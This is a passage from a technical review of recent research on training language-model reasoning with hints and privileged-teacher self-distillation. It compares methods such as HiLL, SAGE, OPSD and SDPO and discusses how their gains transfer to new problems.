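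This still requires the model to sometimes reach the right intermediate step on its own. Qu and colleagues think this is easier for reasoning models because they often restate earlier steps, check them and backtrack. When a guided rollout restates the prefix in the model's own words, the model trains on text close to what it needs for the bare problem.

To test this, they changed the instruction so that the model had to continue without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any of the partial solution. The model then solved more of the guided problems but did worse on the unguided ones when given 32 attempts at each. Its unguided solutions also had less in common with its guided ones. The new instruction may have changed the rollouts in other ways too, but this is a clear case of the guided score rising while the unguided score fell, when the only thing changed was the instruction on how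 to use the hint.

Setlur and colleagues doubt that stitching is the whole explanation. In one experiment, they trained a model on prefixes of a solution to a single hard problem and tracked which theorems it mentioned. More than half of the prefixes referred to the Erdős–Gallai theorem, a result about graphs, and almost 90% of the model's completions did too at first. The share of completions that mentioned it fell steadily during training, while the share that took a different approach, based on a theorem of Dirichlet, grew from under 2%. The same shift appeared in the model's answers to the bare problem.

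If the model had only learned to finish what the prefix began, its approach to the bare problem probably wouldn't have changed. Setlur and colleagues conclude that training changes internal representations that guided and unguided solutions share. Keyword counts on a couple of problems are weak evidence for a general mechanism, but they show that a model can learn to reject the strategy in its hint.

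The hint has to be relevant. Setlur and colleagues also replaced the prefix with a different problem and its full solution. When the two problems called for the same strategy, the model reached 63% within four attempts on the problem it was answering and 60% on the problem in the prompt, which it had never practised. Ordinary training on the first problem alone gave 18%. Including an unrelated problem in the prompt was no better than including none.

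In *H2R*, Tu, Li and Wen (2026) tested the relevance of hints on more problems. They collected 151 competition problems, each with three sub-questions that build on one another. The model trained on the last sub-question, with solutions to the first two as hints. The controls used either hints from a different problem or the correct hints, unlabeled and in reverse order. All the models took the test without hints.

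| Model | No hints | Hints from another problem | Right hints, reversed | Right hints, in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.7% | 10.9% | 15.2% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.6% | 21.7% | 26.1% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.9% | 32.6% | 41.3% | 47.8% |

Irrelevant hints made almost no difference, so the gain doesn't come from longer prompts or from the reward, which also included a language model's rating of the reasoning. The test set has only 46 problems, so each one changes the score by about two points. Tu and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 26 points for the 15-point gain with Qwen2.5-7B. The four conditions ranked in the same order for that model on MATH-500, where accuracy rose from 77.8% without hints to 84.5% with ordered ones.

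### How a hint becomes a shortcut

Even a relevant hint can reveal too much. Xia and colleagues give the example of a hint that states the factors of an expression when the model might have thought of factoring by itself.

Their measure of this, hint reliance, is defined for a rollout τ on a question q with a hint h:

ρ(τ) = log P(τ | q, h) − log P(τ | q)

The logarithms are natural, so a rollout with a reliance of 1 is about 2.7 times as likely with the hint as without it, and a rollout with a reliance of 5 is about 148 times as likely.

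This measure has a simple relationship to the success rates. Let p_h be the model's chance of success with the hint and p its chance without. Among successful rollouts, the share that consists of τ is P(τ | q, h)/p_h with the hint and P(τ | q)/p without. Dividing the first share by the second, taking logarithms and rearranging gives

ρ(τ) = log(p_h / p) + log(share of τ with the hint / share of τ without)

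Now average this over the successful rollouts that the model writes with the hint. The last term becomes a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the hinted successes differ from the unhinted ones. A KL divergence is never negative, so the average reliance ρ is at least log(p_h / p), and therefore

p ≥ p_h · exp(−ρ)

If a model succeeds 50% of the time with hints, a reliance of 1 guarantees that it succeeds at least 18% of the time without them, while a reliance of 5 guarantees only 0.3%.

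Xia and colleagues use this idea in HiLL (hint learning for reinforcement learning), which trains a second model to write hints. When all of the first model's rollouts on a question fail, the second model receives the question, one failed attempt and the reference solution, and writes four hints. Its reward is the chance that a hint produces a group of rollouts with both successes and failures, multiplied by a transfer weight that shrinks as reliance on the hint grows.

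### What the bound leaves open

The inequality compares two success rates of the same model at the same moment. It gives a lower bound on the model's current unaided success rate, which a developer could also estimate by sampling without the hint. It doesn't establish how much that rate will rise after an update on the hinted rollouts, which is what matters for training.

It also implies that the most useful hints must have high reliance. If a hint raises the success rate from 0.1% to 50%, the average reliance is at least log(0.5/0.001), or 6.2, even if the hinted solutions are the same ones the model would write when it succeeds without the hint. Reliance can be low only if the hint helps little or the model could already solve the problem fairly often.

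Reliance is more useful for ranking hints on the same problem, because the unaided success rate p is then the same for every hint. If two hints give equal success rates, the one with lower reliance must have the lower KL divergence, so its successful solutions look more like those the model would find unaided. Training on such solutions plausibly carries over better, but that is a hypothesis about learning and doesn't follow from the bound.

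In practice, HiLL divides each rollout's reliance by its length so that longer solutions aren't penalized more for their length alone. The bound doesn't apply directly to this per-token average. The division also makes the penalty very small for a hint that changes only a few decisive tokens. For example, a total reliance of 6.2 over 1,000 tokens is 0.0062 per token. With Xia and colleagues' settings, the transfer weight is then exp(−0.0062/0.3), which lowers the hint writer's reward by only 2%.

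One of their published examples suggests that this matters. The problem asks for the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, which is 25. HiLL's hint mentions a triangle with sides of 14, 12 and 10 and a result "just above 25". This nearly gives away the answer, though Xia and colleagues present the hint as conceptual. With this hint, the model still succeeded in only 13% of its attempts. A version of HiLL without the transfer weight wrote a much longer hint that set up the triangle and named the law of cosines, and with that hint the model succeeded half the time.

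Despite these weaknesses, the method improved unaided scores. The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO, no hints | HiLL without the transfer weight | HiLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.8% | 21.9% | 23.7% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.8% | 41.1% | 42.7% | 44.2% |

The transfer weight accounts for about a third of HiLL's advantage over GRPO with Llama and about half with Qwen. It kept measured reliance lower throughout training, but it also made the hints shorter and less mathematical, so the experiment can't separate the effect of lower reliance from the effect of shorter hints. Qwen's average on two broader question sets, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, rose from 47.4% with GRPO to 51.0% with HiLL. In other work, however, hints have reduced transfer to more distant problems.

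### How much to reveal, and for how long

A prefix has to be long enough for the model to solve the problem at least some of the time. When Setlur and colleagues gave the untrained model prefixes of increasing length, its accuracy on a problem stayed near zero until the prefix included a key idea, and then jumped. The shortest prefix that works may therefore reveal the idea the model most needs to learn.

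Li and colleagues found that lengthening a hint can sharply reduce a problem's difficulty. With no help, Nemotron-1.5B solved 25% of their 26,000 or so candidate problems on all eight attempts. Giving it a quarter of the solution raised this to only 27%, but giving it half raised it to 68%. Training with half-solutions for all 2,000 steps gave an average benchmark score of 60.3%, no better than training without hints. Training with half-solutions for 100 steps and then quarter-solutions for 1,900 gave 63.3%.

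The schedule that faded the hints may have done better because its hints were weaker, because it had more training problems, or both. The two schedules probably used different problems, since Li and colleagues kept only those that the model solved in at most four of eight attempts with the hint in place. By their counts for the untrained model, about 1,850 problems meet this condition when the hint is half of the solution, and about 10,650 when it is a quarter. A final stage with no hints brought no further gain.

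In SAGE, a method from Liao and colleagues, the model first tries each problem without a hint. If it fails, SAGE moves through up to three levels of increasingly informative hints until a rollout succeeds. The hints fade as the model improves, because it needs them for fewer problems. On a set of very hard problems, SAGE scored 0.9 points higher on average than giving every problem a hint of the same level.

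Mixing in bare problems serves a similar purpose. Once the model starts solving some of them, it directly practices the opening that the prefix used to supply. During PrefixRL training, the share of bare problems on which every rollout failed was consistently lower than in ordinary reinforcement learning. But Setlur and colleagues' prefix-only runs show that some carry-over occurs even without bare problems in the mix. Li and colleagues and Tu and colleagues also improved unaided performance while keeping hints in the prompts throughout training.

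### Who should write the hints

In SAGE, the model writes its own hints as it trains. Liao and colleagues compared these fresh hints with hints the original model wrote beforehand and with hints from a stronger model. The fresh hints did best at every level. Part of the reason could be variety, since a fixed hint repeats each time the problem comes up. Using ten different prewritten hints per problem helped by 0.9 points, but fresh hints still scored 2.0 points higher.

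A hint written in advance can't adjust as the model improves, so one that raises the success rate to 50% at the start may later make the problem too easy. Liao and colleagues ran Scaf-GRPO, an earlier method, with hints from GPT-5.2. It scored slightly below plain GRPO on all three of their models, while SAGE beat GRPO by 1.2 to 2.0 points.

Other results suggest that self-written hints have no special advantage. HiLL, which uses a separate hint writer, scored 0.7 and 1.9 points higher than SAGE on the two models that both studies used. In the ordered condition of Tu and colleagues' experiment, the hints were solutions to the earlier sub-questions, written by a stronger model, o3-mini. With correct human-written solutions instead, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 34.8% to 41.3%. The final question was designed to build on the intermediate results in these hints, which may make the hints harder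 to misuse than general advice.

Adaptive hints also make training slower. On Qwen2.5-7B, SAGE took 2.3 times as long to train as GRPO, and each step of HiLL took about 2.6 times as long, or 3.8 times on Llama. The GRPO runs in these comparisons had the same number of steps but less computation, which gave the hinted methods an advantage that the accuracy figures don't reflect. A faster version of SAGE sets the hint level from the model's success rate in the previous pass through the data. It took only 1.2 times as long as GRPO, but its lead shrank to 1.1 points on Llama, 0.8 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.2 on Qwen3-4B.

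## What does a model learn by imitating a copy of itself that has seen the answer?

The hints in the last section went into the model's own prompt. In self-distillation, only the teacher, a copy of the same model, sees the solution, so the student can't learn to depend on it. But the student is learning to imitate a teacher that knows more than it does, a problem researchers studied before anyone applied the method to language models.

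### The imitation gap

A coin toss decides which of two doors hides a prize. A player can open a door at once, or first spend a move looking through a window to find the prize. A teacher who already knows where it is walks straight to the correct door. A student imitating this teacher sees the same room every time, but the teacher goes left in half of the examples and right in the other half. The student can imitate the teacher most accurately by opening each door with probability ½ and never looking. If the prize is worth 1 and looking reduces the reward by 0.1, this student averages 0.5, while looking first would give 0.9. Researchers call this shortfall the imitation gap.

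More examples don't close the gap, because the student already copies the teacher as well as it can without seeing the answer. Training on the student's own attempts doesn't close it either. If the student happened to look, the teacher could show it the right door, but the teacher's advice at the start of the game is still to open a door without looking first.

Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist proposed learning using privileged information in 2009. In 2016, David Lopez-Paz and colleagues connected it with distillation, which trains one model to match another. In the classic setting, a program learns to classify examples using extra information that it won't have later, such as a pathologist's report on a medical image. A classifier doesn't choose what to look at, so it has no habit of seeking information that this training could weaken.

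Robots choose their own actions, yet imitating a better-informed teacher often works for them. Developers may use simulation to train a teacher that is given exact information about how slippery the ground is, then train a student to copy it using only the robot's own sensors. The student's feet slip on ice whatever it does, so its recent sensor readings show roughly how slippery the ground is. Imitation works when the student picks up the missing information while copying the teacher, but fails when getting that information takes an action the teacher never needs.

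A maths problem has features of both cases. The problem statement determines the answer, so nothing is hidden in the way that the result of the coin toss is. But the student still has to find the answer by trying an approach, noticing that it fails and going back, just as it has to look through the window in the other case. A teacher that has read "let t = x²" has little reason to consider anything else, or to write "wait, that can't be right".

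### The loss and the first results

Let x be a problem, s its solution and y₁, …, y_T the student's attempt. Self-distillation minimises

(1/T) · Σₜ D( P(· | x, s, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ P(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

The first distribution is the teacher's prediction of the next token and the second is the student's. D measures how far apart they are, usually as a KL divergence. With the forward KL divergence, an update shifts the student's score for each token in proportion to the difference between the two probabilities. If the student gives "wait" a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 5%, the update makes "wait" less likely, whether or not the student needed to stop and check.

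The attraction is that every token provides a training signal, even when all the attempts in a group fail and GRPO would learn nothing.

In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) introduced on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), the version with a frozen teacher and a written solution. They compare it to DAgger, a 2011 robotics method in which a teacher corrects the learner in situations the learner has reached. They trained three Qwen3 models and tested them without solutions on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. At each model's best checkpoint, OPSD had raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 43.4% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, from 61.2% to 63.6% for the 4-billion one and from 61.8% to 64.8% for the 8-billion one. GRPO's best checkpoints scored 37.7%, 62.7% and 64.0%. OPSD also used far less computation, with one attempt of 1,024 tokens per problem compared with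 GRPO's eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each. By the end of OPSD training, however, the 4-billion model's gain had shrunk to 0.2 points.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes SDPO (self-distillation policy optimisation), which needs no written solutions. The teacher receives a successful attempt from the same group of rollouts, if there is one, and feedback such as an error message. In one illustration, the model writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The teacher's predictions then differ from the student's only at the few tokens responsible for the mistake. On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems, Qwen3-8B scored 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. Across science questions and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, and SDPO's answers were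 sometimes a small fraction of the length.

The third method, π-Distill, is for agents that work through a task in many steps. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) wanted to train small models on the successful runs of a stronger model whose actions are visible but whose reasoning is hidden. The teacher and student in π-Distill share the same weights, but only the teacher sees the stronger model's actions when doing the task. One part of the objective rewards the teacher for succeeding while staying close to what the student would do. The other trains the student to produce the teacher's successful runs.

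On new travel-planning tasks, Qwen3-8B succeeded 27.5% of the time after ordinary reinforcement learning, 32.3% after fine-tuning on the stronger model's full reasoning followed by reinforcement learning, and 44.1% after the best variant of π-Distill. On customer-service tasks for an online shop, the success rates were 23.9%, 29.1% and 31.1%, respectively.

### What the teacher's confidence does to the student

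Soon after these results, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, reported large drops in mathematics performance. They first examined how a model writes when it has privileged information. They took 100 problems that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved in one to four of eight attempts. They gave the model four levels of information and counted how often it used ten words that tend to express doubt, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check".

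| What the model saw | Correct | Tokens per answer | Words of doubt per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Also the final write-up of a solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Also an answer it had written after seeing the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Also the full solution, including the reasoning behind it | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Shorter answers account for much of the drop in words of doubt, but the rate of these words also fell, from about 14 to about 5 per thousand tokens. The model was given the full solution, which left little uncertainty to express.

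Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers written with the full solution in view, and separately on 800 correct answers written without it. The table shows accuracy on new problems, with no solutions provided.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| On unguided answers | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
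| On solution-guided answers | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

Every training answer was correct, so the damage must come from how the guided answers were written. They expressed less doubt, but they were also much shorter, at about 2,000 tokens against 12,000 for the unguided ones, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. A model that learns to stop after 2,000 tokens has less room to recover from a wrong start, whatever words it uses.

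On-policy training had a similar effect. With a teacher that saw the full solution, SDPO lowered the same model's AIME 2024 accuracy by about 40%, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. A teacher that saw only the final write-up did less harm, but the student still ended below where it started. Updating the teacher along with the student increased the harm. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a feedback loop in which a more confident student becomes a more confident teacher.

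To test the role of doubt more directly, they trained with GRPO but penalised every use of the ten words, even in correct attempts. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under SDPO. Because no privileged teacher was involved, this is good evidence that suppressing such words does harm. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of expressing less doubt from the effect of shorter answers, and a penalty on "check" also discourages actual checking.

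Kim and colleagues attribute SDPO's strong results on science and coding to the limited variety of the problems. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions but only six types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights. The coding set has 131 problems, which the original experiment used for both training and testing. A model that has practised the same kind of question hundreds of times has less need to weigh alternatives.

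One experiment compared SDPO with GRPO by training Qwen3-8B on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 maths problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores, with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO even on the training problems. On new problems from AIME 2024 and MATH-500, GRPO did better the more problems it had trained on. SDPO lowered scores on these new problems most when it had the fewest training problems, and even with the full set of about 14,000 it stayed below the original model. More varied training problems therefore reduce the harm SDPO does to performance on new problems, but they also remove its advantage on the training problems.

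### Separating old problems from new ones

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, tested whether SDPO's coding gains hold on unseen problems. The original experiment used the same problems for training and testing, and only some of the test cases that check each program were new. Adhinarta and colleagues split the problems in half and trained three models on one half. The table shows the change in accuracy after 200 training steps, in percentage points, averaged over four runs.

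| Model | SDPO, training problems with new test cases | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

The first column reproduces the kind of gain that Hübotter and colleagues reported, and shows that the programs do solve the training problems. A program that passes half of a problem's test cases is usually correct and passes the rest too. But SDPO mostly taught the model to solve those particular problems, and left it with fewer distinct solutions to each one. The unseen half has only about 65 problems, so one problem is worth about 1.5 points, and SDPO's changes for the two Qwen models could be noise. Its shortfall against GRPO is harder to dismiss because it appears in all three models.

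Which method scores higher also depends on how long training runs. After 80 steps, roughly where the original comparison ended, SDPO was ahead of GRPO on the training problems for every model. GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps on the Qwen models, but not on Olmo.

The science and tool-use results follow a similar pattern. Adhinarta and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3-8B on biology, chemistry, materials science, physics and tool use, then tested each copy on all five. Average accuracy on the trained subject rose from 49.6% to 66.1% with SDPO and 67.0% with GRPO. SDPO was clearly better in chemistry, at 77.7% against GRPO's 68.9%. But training with SDPO on any of the four sciences lowered average accuracy on the other subjects by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it by about one point. After SDPO training on physics, tool-use accuracy fell from 57.9% to 12.5%, though results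 varied widely between runs. Tool use was the only subject where SDPO training didn't lower average accuracy on the others. It raised it by 0.9 points, while GRPO training on tool use lowered it by 2.1.

### Comparing the updates themselves

Why should copying a better-informed teacher improve the student at all? The usual argument imagines an ideal teacher, which gives an answer y the probability

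P*(y) ∝ P(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

where P(y) is the student's probability, R(y) is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and β sets how strongly the teacher favours correct answers. This teacher multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor and then rescales. It favours correct answers but has no preference for short or confident ones. Adhinarta and colleagues prove that copying it would push the model's weights in exactly the same direction as reinforcement learning on the reward.

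A teacher model that has read a solution may rate answers that resemble that solution above other correct answers, and a confident wrong step above a hesitant right one. To see how much this matters, Adhinarta and colleagues calculated the first update each method would make and compared its direction with the GRPO update on unseen problems. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

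For maths with Qwen3-8B, GRPO's update on the training problems had a similarity of +0.12, while the similarity for six versions of OPSD was between −0.17 and −0.16. For coding with the same model, the similarity was +0.12 for GRPO and −0.17 for SDPO. On the other two models, SDPO's similarity was slightly positive but still lower than GRPO's. OPSD's updates were far more consistent between runs than GRPO's, so noise doesn't explain the low similarity.

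This comparison is limited because it uses GRPO on unseen problems as the standard, which favours a method that is also GRPO, and because it describes only the first small step from the original model. Some versions of OPSD whose first step was in the "wrong" direction by this standard went on to raise test accuracy considerably, so they evidently improved in a different way from the one reinforcement learning would take at first.

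### The solution or the thinking mode?

That other way involves thinking mode, which developers can turn on or off in Qwen3 models. When it is on, the model writes a long block of reasoning before its answer. Otherwise it answers directly, though it may still show some steps. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the student wrote its training attempts with thinking off, and the teacher judged them with thinking on. The teacher therefore had two advantages, the solution and the thinking mode.

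Adhinarta and colleagues varied them separately. They gave the teacher the right solution, the solution to a different problem, or no solution, and tested Qwen3-8B on the three competitions with thinking off. The untrained model scored 19.3%.

| Teacher's thinking mode | Right solution | Solution to another problem | No solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 33.1% | 33.2% | 44.6% |
| Off | 19.5% | 19.1% | 20.4% |

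Nearly all of the gain depends on the teacher's thinking mode. Showing the teacher the right solution worked no better than showing it a wrong one, and showing it no solution worked much better than either. Students of thinking teachers learned to think even with thinking mode off, when the model normally doesn't. Their answers became about three to six times as long, and many contained a marker that closes a thinking block.

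With thinking on, as in the original paper, Qwen3-8B averaged between 64.5% and 65.3% after every version of OPSD, including those where the teacher had no solution, compared with 63.1% before training. The smallest model is a partial exception because, with thinking off, it did better when the teacher's prompt included a solution, even one to another problem. It scored 12.3% after training with a thinking teacher that had no solution, 19.5% when that teacher had the right solution, and 22.1% when it had a solution to another problem.

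*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* examines where the solution's value is lost. The teacher can use the solution. On problems that Qwen3-8B had failed 12 times out of 12, seeing it raised the teacher's accuracy from 0% to 58.6%, while a solution to another problem raised it to only 1.4%. The solution also helped the teacher recover from mistakes in the student's work. But when asked whether the work so far was correct, teachers with the solution caught only 13% to 25.5% of the errors. The teacher seems to often reach the right answer by following the solution, without working out where the student went wrong.

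The teacher's probabilities had the same weakness. They should disagree more with wrong attempts than with right ones, but in most settings the size of the disagreement barely distinguished the two. In a pilot, the audit also trained students on corrections that other models had verified. The students got better at predicting those corrections, but no better at making them when they had to continue from a mistake. The pilot had little room to show an improvement, because it held out only 20 to 25 problems per model and the original models already got 86–92% of the answers right.

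He, Li and colleagues (2026) go further in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, claiming that the teacher works only as a switch that makes the student think more or less. They kept thinking off for both teacher and student throughout, so no thinking mode could pass from one to the other. With the plain loss, students moved closer to the teacher, wrote less and got worse. Qwen3-1.7B's answers shrank from about 3,900 tokens to 2,500, and its AIME 2024 accuracy fell from 14.8% to about 9.4%.

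OPSD also caps each token's contribution to the loss so that stylistic words don't dominate. With a very low cap, the students improved but moved away from the teacher. Suppose the student gives "so" a probability of 80% and "wait" 20%, while the teacher gives them 95% and 5%. The term for "so" is 0.95 × log(0.95/0.80), or about 0.16. This is above the cap, so the term stops pulling the student towards the teacher. Under He and colleagues' formula, the update's target is then 76% for "so" and 24% for "wait", which moves "wait" further from the teacher's 5%.

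They next trained students to move away from the teacher. Qwen3-8B's AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 27.1% to 73.8%, with answers almost four times as long. Showing the teacher solutions to unrelated problems worked about as well as showing it the right ones. The same model scored 75.8% in Zhao and colleagues' tests with its thinking mode on and no extra training, so the reversal seems to have given the model access to reasoning it could already do. A stronger form of the method also lengthened answers to the 32,000-token limit within 60 steps, by which point none finished and accuracy was zero.

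These findings conflict less than they seem to. A thinking mode makes the teacher favour longer reasoning, while a solution makes it favour shorter reasoning, even if the solution belongs to another problem. That would explain why a thinking teacher with no solution did best in Adhinarta and colleagues' table. But "never about teaching knowledge" is too strong as a general claim. The experiments by He and colleagues trained only on maths, with one run per setting, and other experiments have found gains that seem to need privileged information.

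Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, removed the difference in thinking mode another way, by using the same mode for student, teacher and test. OPSD then lowered average accuracy across three Qwen3 models from 53.5% to 50.7% with thinking on, and from 15.8% to 15.2% with thinking off. A non-thinking teacher lowered accuracy the most, from 53.5% to 36.6% for thinking students. Longer training and longer student attempts generally made the results worse. When only 256 tokens of each attempt counted towards the loss, using the first 256 worked best and the last 256 worst. Some models could still make small gains if the attempts were short.

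### Proposed repairs

If seeing the solution changes the teacher's style more than its judgement, one remedy is to remove the change in style. Purified OPSD, a method by Shen and colleagues, discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution alone and keeps the target close to the original model's predictions. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* compared it with standard OPSD, using thinking mode for both teacher and student. After 100 steps, Qwen3 models trained with the purified version scored 0.7 to 1.9 points higher than the original models on new competition problems, while those trained with the standard version scored 1.9 to 3.6 points lower. Olmo-3-7B-Think scored 55.8% before training, 58.5% after the purified version and 52.4% after the standard version.

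These gains are small, but they are some of the best evidence that privileged information can help in mathematics. If the teacher used the same thinking mode as the student and did not see the solution, the two would be identical, so the loss would be zero and training would not change the student. The improvement must therefore have come from the teacher's extra input. Showing that the content of the solution matters would require a control in which the teacher sees a solution to a different problem.

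Other repairs bring back the reward that pure self-distillation leaves out, so the teacher alone no longer determines what counts as an improvement. In RLSD, as Li and colleagues describe it, the reward determines whether a token becomes more or less likely, and the teacher affects only by how much. SRPO uses GRPO for correct attempts and self-distillation for failed ones. A simpler precaution is to give the teacher less information. Kim and colleagues found less damage when the teacher was given only the write-up. Even a teacher stronger than the student may do better with less information. When He and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter model to teach a 1.7-billion-parameter one, the student averaged 53.6% on seven benchmarks if the teacher was given only the problems and 51.2% if it was also given the solutions.

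### When the method helps

Self-distillation is most useful when the model will later face the kind of problem it trained on, such as chemistry questions of six fixed types, or when it can learn during the task what the teacher already knew. At the extreme, a model can train on a single problem in order to solve it. Hübotter and colleagues did this with very hard programming problems, which the original model solved less than 3% of the time even with 64 attempts. SDPO found solutions with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling. Transfer to other problems doesn't matter in this case because the developer needs only one working program.

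Agent tasks are closer to the robot on ice. A customer-service agent doesn't know a shopper's order number at first, but it can look the number up, and the result then appears in its input. In Penaloza and colleagues' experiments with these tasks, a student trained only on its teacher's runs did best when the teacher had seen just the names of the stronger model's actions, without details such as customer names. This may be because such a teacher still has to look things up, so the student can copy that behaviour. More generally, π-Distill tended to work less well the further the information moved the teacher from the student's normal behaviour. Penaloza and colleagues' version of OPSD, which adds a reward for completing the task, often did best with the most detailed information.

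The teacher also has to be able to use the information. In one travel-planning setup, the information made the untrained teacher worse, and a student that only copied the teacher gained little. Training the teacher to use the information, in addition to training the student, solved the problem.

The agents' gains partly carried over to other tasks. On seven search benchmarks not used in training, π-Distill beat the original model at both Qwen3 sizes, while ordinary reinforcement learning made both worse. OPSD with a reward improved the 8-billion-parameter model but harmed the 4-billion one. SDPO, by contrast, lost performance outside its training subjects. The difference may come from combining a task reward with feedback from the environment, but no experiment has varied the two separately.

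Evidence is divided on whether the method helps with continual learning, where a model learns new tasks one after another without losing old skills. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues argue in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) that it does. According to a summary by Adhinarta and colleagues, a later study, *Denser ≠ Better*, found that SDPO failed in continual-learning settings where GRPO succeeded.

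Model size may matter too. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO's advantage in coding grew with model size, and they suggest that larger models are better at using feedback in their input. But these results come from the test that reused the training problems, so they don't show that larger models transfer better. The critical studies here used models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they don't show how well self-distillation would work on much larger ones.

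## At equal training scores, which scaffolds narrow what is learned?

The experiments on hints and self-distillation used different models, problems and stopping points, so their results are hard to compare. In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained one model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on the same 64 competitive programming problems with each method. They measured how far each method's gains spread, from the training problems to unrelated ones.

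### Five distances from one problem

One training problem has a maze with two rows and many columns. The player has to get from the top left corner to the bottom right, but cells keep turning from ground to lava and back, one at a time. After each change, the program must output whether a safe route exists. Searching the whole maze every time would be too slow. The way is blocked only if a lava cell in one row touches a lava cell in the other, along a side or at a corner, so a faster program just keeps count of such pairs.

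The model's tests are at five distances from this problem:

- The same problem, solved in Python as in training.
- The same problem, solved in C++.
- The same problem with a new story, in which a maintenance trolley moves between two parallel railway lines whose segments close and reopen. The input format, the test cases and the solution stay the same.
- A different problem of the same type, such as finding the fewest buses needed to travel between two cities.
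- An unrelated problem, picked at random from the same source.

The types are broad, such as graph theory or dynamic programming, and about 17% of the unrelated problems share a type with their training problem by chance. The two far distances therefore differ less than a reader would expect from their names.

### Why compare models at equal recall?

Models learn the training problems at different speeds depending on the training method. If one model solves 80% of them and another solves 50%, the first will probably also do better in C++ and with new stories, even if its training method is no better at producing transfer. Zhang and colleagues therefore saved checkpoints throughout training and compared those with equal recall, meaning the success rate on the original 64 problems when the prompts contain no hints.

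"Recall" is a slightly misleading name for this score, because the untrained model already solves the problems 26% of the time and a method that improves programming in general will also raise the score.

The table shows success rates at about 60% recall.

| Training | Steps | Same problem | In C++ | New story | Same type | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26% | 24% | 29% | 24% | 22% |
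| GRPO | 170 | 60% | 54% | 38% | 33% | 35% |
| SFT on reference solutions | 900 | 61% | 41% | 31% | 19% | 22% |
| SFT on the model's own correct solutions | 250 | 60% | 40% | 34% | 29% | 31% |
| SFT on solutions by GPT-OSS-20B | 400 | 60% | 28% | 23% | 17% | 14% |
| Self-distillation | 60 | 61% | 51% | 40% | 13% | 16% |
| GRPO with pseudocode hints | 70 | 60% | 57% | 38% | 23% | 27% |
| GRPO with key-idea hints | 60 | 60% | 56% | 35% | 22% | 29% |

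Each figure averages eight attempts at each of 64 problems, so one problem is worth about 1.6 points. The results have no error bars. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, scored 29% on problems of the same type at this recall, four points below GRPO, so differences of that size shouldn't be given much weight.

### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

GRPO beat SFT on reference solutions no matter how much the test problems differed from the training problems. SFT lost almost all of its gain when the story changed, and the SFT model did worse than before training on other problems of the same type. GRPO gained 9 points on problems of the same type and 13 on unrelated problems, which looks like a general improvement at programming in addition to what the model learned about the training problems.

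Averaged over training, 17.6% of the SFT model's C++ attempts failed to compile, against 5.5% for GRPO. Zhang and colleagues conclude that imitating the surface of Python solutions damaged the model's C++. But the model trained on its own correct solutions had a compile-error rate of only 6.8% and still solved just 40% of the problems in C++, so compile errors are probably not the main reason for the gap between SFT and GRPO.

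GPT-5.2 sorted the failed attempts by cause, one of which was choosing the wrong kind of algorithm. On the original problems, GRPO reduced these failures from 116 to 44, and SFT reduced them to 62. With the new stories, GRPO reduced them from 177 to 125, but SFT reduced them only to 172, so the SFT model had mostly learned which algorithm went with which story.

The source of the solutions also matters. SFT on the model's own correct solutions did almost as well as GRPO at the two far distances. SFT on solutions from GPT-OSS-20B, another company's model, did worse than no training everywhere except in C++ and on the training problems. The ranking matches how well the model predicted each set of solutions. Perplexity, which is 1 for text the model predicts perfectly, was 1.30 for its own solutions, 2.51 for the reference solutions and 4.29 for GPT-OSS-20B's.

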